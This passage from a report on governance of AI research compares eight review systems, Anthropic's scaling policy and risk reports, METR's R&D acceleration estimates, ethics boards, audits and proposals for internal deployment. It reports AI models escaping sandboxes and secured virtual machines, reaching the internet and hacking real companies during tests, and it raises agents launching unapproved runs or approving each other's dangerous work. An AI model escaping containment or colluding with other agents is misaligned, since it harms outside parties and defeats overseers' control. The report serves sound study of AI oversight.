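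Although the officer holds many roles, staff can report a violation to an executive who does not work under the officer, and they can take a complaint about the officer to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation and to update the board every quarter on the reports it receives. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published a procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might violate the policy.

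Anthropic's scaling policy requires that at least 200 employees receive each risk report unredacted. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text, but Anthropic decided that some information had become too sensitive to share that widely as the company grew. Other employees with regular clearance now receive a version with as few redactions as possible. Two hundred readers can still catch a misleading public summary if some of them work on the subject and feel safe enough to object.

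### What the reports disclose about internal models

Anthropic deploys its frontier models to its own staff before releasing them, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, so internal use can begin before outsiders know that a model exists. The scaling policy partly covers this stage. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next risk report must also explain how the company made such deployment decisions and whether they still look reasonable.

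Both requirements concern what Anthropic tells the public, usually afterward, and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in thirty days. The officer may well examine an important model before employees start using it, since the job includes approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. But the policy does not define which decisions are relevant or require a fixed set of tests before internal use.

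The risk report of August 2026 revealed that Anthropic was using an unreleased model, called Model 2, that it intended to keep internal. Outsiders could not have found this out on their own. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it could have kept secret.

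Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that part of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions, and that they did not change their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had only the internal report to work from. They could test Anthropic's reasoning but could not check whether it had omitted unfavorable facts.

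### A threshold measured at 1.97

METR had much more access when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The policy treats such acceleration as dangerous because it could bring all the other risks sooner. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double for reasons that plausibly include automation. It must also seem likely that the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

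Doubling the pace of AI development here means making two years' progress in one, not that each researcher gets twice as much done. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally make AI development nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February. In July 2026 it specified that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI doubled it again, the measured pace would be unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The distinction makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but it also lets a company depend heavily on AI to do its research without triggering the rule.

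METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already argued that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that by August, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the results to be informative. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of overall progress.

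Anthropic's public report put the speedup from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration.

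METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking it had not. "Less than two" was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it hid how close the guess was to the threshold. A reader who learned that the estimate was 1.97 would have known to expect a change soon.

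*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a second METR study found capabilities at Anthropic now improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. When the range is that wide, no single measurement can show whether a company is just below or just above twice its earlier pace, so if Anthropic waits until it is sure, it will probably act late.

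METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders could not check it. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is both commercial and safety-related, which makes the redactions harder to judge than Google's attempt to withdraw Timnit Gebru's paper. METR could still say what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust.

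On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Two weeks earlier, it had warned them that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. It was good that the policy allowed expectations to count, because this let the company act before the evidence was complete.

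Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behavior, stronger tests of its safeguards and far more internal monitoring. It is less clear whether its conditional promises and the rule on outside review now apply. Both depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic's statement was about its expected pace of progress, and the day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the answer may depend on how that person reads the definition of "highly capable".

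### What the policy leaves to individual researchers

Under this policy, the researcher who wants to reward a model for completing long programming tasks would not have to get her topic approved or submit a plan before an ordinary run. If the run produced a much more dangerous model, Anthropic would have to assess it, but only after the experiment was over. The policy is only one part of the company's approach to safety, and her team or the security department may have stricter rules. Outsiders cannot count on those rules because Anthropic can change them without announcing it.

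Some known lapses fall into this gap. In one set of cybersecurity tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic did not notice until it searched its records after the events at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz. Some of those models hacked real companies. The problem was a badly isolated test, which a review of the model's general abilities would not have found. His commentary on the August report also lists training directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and giving agents unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Checking the training data or the agents' permissions before the work began might have caught either mistake.

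Anthropic intends to close part of this gap through monitoring. Its "eyes on everything" plan is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, training data that conflicts with its principles, and worrying behavior by people or models. This would spare researchers the wait for a signature that Bailyn's interviewees resented. But a researcher might hesitate to discuss a problem with an outside evaluator if software were monitoring employees for suspicious behavior. Clear rules about which outside contacts are permitted would matter as much here as they did at OpenAI.

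Reviewing every experiment by hand may also be getting harder. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated very roughly that AI lets Anthropic's researchers do in one day what would otherwise take ten. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. If that led to ten times as many proposals, the reviewers in the earlier example, who could spend two hours on each of 100 projects a month, would have 12 minutes for each of 1,000. The increase would probably be smaller, because experiments also need computing power.

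The same acceleration makes periodic reports less useful. METR published its review of the research section 113 days after the date the August report covered. At double the old pace, those 113 days would bring more progress than seven months used to, and the models in use by November may have differed greatly from those under review.

An employee who sees a dangerous experiment can tell her manager or a safety colleague, but the policy's reporting system covers only possible violations. If no rule required anyone to review the experiment, she may have no violation to report. Anthropic could fix this by letting any employee request a review of a run and requiring a written answer before the run continues. This would not require every project to wait for approval.

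## Comparing the review designs

The table below compares eight review systems by the six features introduced at the start.

| System | Trigger | Timing | Reviewers | Power | Appeal | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs, about 1960 | New project, then yearly ranking | Briefly before, mostly after | Department heads | Reassign people, end lines of work | Informal, through a senior manager | Signed notebooks |
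| DuPont's Haskell Laboratory | Usually a department's request | Often after production began | Company toxicologists | Advice | Managers could ignore the advice | Internal reports, some articles |
| Biosafety committees | Class of experiment | Before the work, or as it starts | Scientists and at least two outsiders | Approve or refuse | No formal route | Minutes, online since 2025 |
| Facebook, 2016 | Every research project | Before | A research lead, then five employees for sensitive projects | Any of the five could block | None described | No published figures |
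| Stanford's ethics review | Grant application | Before funding | Professors from several fields | Hold back the grant | Written replies to the panel | Comments and a published study |
| Google's publication review | Finished paper | After the research | Researchers, lawyers, public relations staff, executives | Change, delay or block a paper | No clear route | Authors may not see the reasons |
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | Large reinforcement learning run | Before and during | A dissenter, then senior leaders | Each leader has a veto | None described | Safety case and dissent report |
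| Anthropic's scaling policy | Schedule, or a much more capable model | Mostly after training | Specialists, executives, some outsiders | Executives decide | Staff can report violations | Public report with redactions |

In all eight systems, reviewers depend heavily on what the people doing the work tell them. For example, a biologist reports which organism she is using, and OpenAI's training team writes its own safety case. Most of the reviewers also work for the organization that wants the project to succeed.

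Appeals are the weakest feature of almost all eight review systems. None seems to have given researchers a formal right to appeal a refusal to someone who had no part in the decision, though Stanford's researchers could respond to the panel and sometimes persuaded it to drop a question.

The systems differ most in when review happens and how much power the reviewers have. Biosafety committees, Facebook's group and Stanford's panel could hold back a plan while it was still easy to change. Google's reviewers have similar power but use it after the research is finished. Anthropic's executives can stop development, but they mainly review whole models. OpenAI's guidelines combine a veto with an automatic pause during the work, which suits a model that changes as it trains. These guidelines are the newest of the eight systems, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice.

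### An AI ethics board

One proposal is to give an AI company an ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes five decisions in setting one up. The company first chooses the board's job, such as overseeing releases and publications, helping to assess risks, or receiving reports from whistleblowers. It then decides whether the board will be a group of employees or a separate organization under contract. Next it appoints members, sets the voting rules (including whether decisions are binding), and provides money and information.

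A board of employees can find out more easily what is happening in the company, but managers can disband it or punish its members. An outside board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding. Even then, the company could ignore a decision and risk only a claim for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a board with that much power.

Several companies had already tried weaker boards that could only advise. Google closed an outside advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's board resigned in 2022 after the company, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations drew attention to the plan, but members who resign can't use that protest again. An advisory board also depends on the company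 to ask its opinion, much as Haskell depended on DuPont's departments to request tests.

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions. Meta funds it through a trust several years in advance, so an unwelcome ruling doesn't immediately threaten its $20 million annual budget. But Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, while an AI lab may be unable to recover a model that escapes. The board must also give members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and normally two days' notice of a remote one, whereas OpenAI's long-running model took only an hour to find a hole in its sandbox.

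An outside board is therefore a poor choice for supervising training runs. It would be better suited to hearing appeals, which the AI labs' systems lack. A researcher whose paper or experiment had been stopped could wait a few weeks for a fair hearing, since the stopped work would do no harm in the meantime.

The voting rules would need care because, as Schuett and colleagues warn, a board may fail to act if it needs too large a majority. A deadlock stops safe work if projects need the board's approval, and lets dangerous work continue if the board has to vote to stop a project.

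### An internal audit function

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report to its board of directors. Listed companies and banks commonly have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI lab could do the same. A chief audit executive studies the company's risks, lists the activities that might need checking and proposes a plan to the directors. Once they approve it, auditors examine the chosen controls and report what they find. The auditors can be employees, outside specialists or a mixture.

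Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. A model audit checks, for example, whether a test of dangerous abilities measures what it should. A system audit checks whether access controls, logs and monitors work in daily use. A governance audit examines who approved a decision and whether anyone could override it. Model audits cost the most and go out of date fastest, while governance audits are the cheapest and stay current longest.

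System audits fit the known failures best. Anthropic left its weapons classifiers off some contractors' chats for almost a year, and Texas A&M let people without approval handle dangerous microbes. In both cases, an auditor could have compared a list of what should have been protected with a list of what actually was protected. That comparison takes persistence more than expertise in AI or microbiology.

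However, an audit can take months, while a dangerous run may need to be stopped within minutes. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so about three would appear between yearly audits. They discuss more frequent checks, including continuous ones, but these take up more of the development and safety teams' time.

DuPont's history suggests another limit of audits. Auditors could have told the directors that tap water exceeded the company's own guideline for PFOA, but the directors could still have hidden this from the public. Audits are most useful when directors want to know about problems or have to answer to someone else. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts some pressure on directors, since companies that sign it must make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks and report the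 results to the board.

### Apollo Research's scheme for internal deployment

Apollo Research's proposal is about the moment when a company's own staff start to use a new model. Stix and colleagues would have the company create an internal deployment team of employees and a more independent overseeing board. The board could consist of outside experts or, for models that threaten national security, government officials. The process would work as follows:

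1. The team tests the model before colleagues can use it. The tests look for dangerous abilities and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.
2. If a result crosses a "tripwire", a limit the company set in advance, the team applies the safeguards the company promised for that case.
3. The team sends the board a report on the tests and safeguards, with a description of what the model can do.
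4. The board asks for more evidence if necessary and decides whether staff may use the model.
5. If the board agrees, it specifies which people and AI systems may use the model, and for what.
6. The board reviews how they use it, checks their permissions and asks the team for new tests as the model changes.

The company would also share some of this information with selected staff and government agencies, and prepare a disaster plan with the government.

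More than a year ago, Apollo proposed a firm rule that labs test every highly advanced model before using it internally. Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still lack such a rule, and OpenAI's framework covers internal models only in some cases.

The scheme might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The models escaped during a test of their hacking ability, and the scheme's first step includes such tests, so that step can itself be dangerous. The company would need to secure the test environment before the team began testing, and have someone other than the testers check it.

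An outside board would also depend on the company for information. In December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited Apollo's pilot to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. A deployment board could avoid such a dispute if, before the board made a decision, the company had to show it everything the deployment team had seen.

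### A worked example with imaginary numbers

A part-time ethics board, a few auditors or a deployment board could not examine every experiment, so a lab would still need triage. The arithmetic example below uses invented numbers to show when triage helps.

A lab runs 1,000 projects a year, of which 20 are hazardous. A full review delays a project by 10 days and catches 80 percent of the hazardous ones. If the lab fully reviews every project, it loses 10,000 project-days and misses 4 hazardous projects.

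With triage, a reviewer first spends half a day on each project, which takes 500 project-days. Triage flags 90 percent of the hazardous projects (18) and 5 percent of the safe ones (49). These 67 projects get a full review, which adds 670 days, for a total of 1,170. Triage misses 2 hazards and full review misses 20 percent of the other 18, or 3.6, so the lab misses 5.6 in all. Compared with full review of every project, triage cuts the delay by 88 percent but lets 1.6 more hazards through.

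But the full reviewers now have 67 projects instead of 1,000, so they can examine each one more closely. To match full review of all 1,000, they need to catch 16 of the 18 hazardous projects they see, or 88.9 percent. If they catch more, triage misses fewer hazards. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Design | Project-days of delay | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 10,000 | 4.0 |
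| Triage, then full review of flagged projects | 1,170 | 5.6 |
| Same, but full reviewers catch 95% of the hazards they see | 1,170 | 2.9 |
| Same, but triage flags 20% of safe projects | 2,640 | 5.6 |
| Same, but triage takes two days | 2,670 | 5.6 |
| Same, but researchers understate risks and triage flags only 60% of hazardous projects | 1,110 | 10.4 |

Slower or more cautious triage takes more time, but still far less than reviewing everything. Misleading forms do much more damage, because if triage flags only 12 of the 20 hazardous projects, even perfect reviewers will miss the other 8, twice as many as under full review. A misleading form would also make full review less accurate, but reviewers would have ten days to notice the problem.

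The lab could check for this by fully reviewing 100 of the 939 projects that triage had cleared. This would add 1,000 project-days and catch about 0.7 hazards on average. The chance of finding any would be roughly even, so one clean sample would prove little. The checks might still be worthwhile if they made researchers more candid, though a review process that researchers did not dread might also do that.

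Suppose that a single missed hazard is as harmful as 20,000 project-days of delay, twice the delay from reviewing everything. The combined harm from delays and missed hazards is then equivalent to 90,000 project-days under full review and about 113,000 under the basic version of triage, so full review is better despite the long waits. But if the lighter load lets reviewers catch 95 percent of the hazards in the work they review, the total for triage falls to about 59,000. When a missed hazard is this harmful, the lab should choose the design that misses fewer hazards, even if it involves fewer reviews.

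In the example, review harms safe projects only by delaying them. If full reviewers also wrongly refused 5 percent of the safe projects they saw, reviewing everything would end 49 of them, while triage would end two or three. The example also assumes that every hazard is equally bad. A real lab could send its largest runs straight to full review and use triage for the rest.

### What is different about AI research

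AI researchers may run many small experiments in the time a biologist needs for one. If the imaginary lab ran 20,000 experiments a year, half a day of triage for each would take 10,000 project-days, as many as the full reviews took before. The lab would have to sort experiments by class, as NIH did when it exempted routine work with harmless bacteria. When a researcher requests computing power, software could check which model she plans to use, what tools it will have and whether it can reach the internet. She could start at once unless these details put the experiment in a higher-risk class.

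Some risks appear only after a run begins. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its improved containment, they found ways to escape from secured virtual machines and to reach the internet. If 5 of the imaginary lab's 20 hazards appeared only during the work, a full review of every project at the start would miss 8 hazards instead of 4, and even better reviewers could not catch those 5 at that stage.

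Monitoring and a quick way to stop a run are therefore essential. OpenAI trains its models offline and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That speed helps only if the order comes quickly, and OpenAI's August rule allowed staff 30 minutes to decide whether an alert was false.

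AI agents can also start experiments themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no single checkpoint can capture the risk when an AI system can call on other systems, change their code and launch training runs. Each step may look harmless to a reviewer who sees only that step. A review process that relies on submitted forms would also probably miss runs that an agent starts without permission.

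*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) recommends that labs be able to detect when agents misuse large amounts of computing power. Its proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants and include limits on the computing power for each experiment and a plan to restrict or shut down suspicious agents. A lab could go further and refuse computing power to any run that lacks a registration and a responsible human. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

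AI triage would save time, but Clymer and colleagues warn against relying on AI systems to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. An agent might approve another agent's dangerous run by mistake or on purpose. Fixed rules about models, tools and network access are cruder, but a person can check whether the software applied them correctly.

Finally, a lab may fear that its rivals won't wait. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all labs show their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of ability, starting with whether people can monitor the model. It left the exact threshold open and, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) points out, did not settle who would verify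 a lab's claims.

Competition with other labs is a weak reason to skip review altogether. In the imaginary lab, triage and full review together delay a project by little more than a day on average. A rival would gain much more from a long pause in one of the lab's largest training runs, where rules shared across labs would help most.

The law does not yet clearly provide such rules. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Stix and colleagues think the Act could apply once a company puts a model into service for its own use. Even under their reading, the research and testing before that point would fall outside the Act, so a European rival could still train a dangerous model without waiting for approval.
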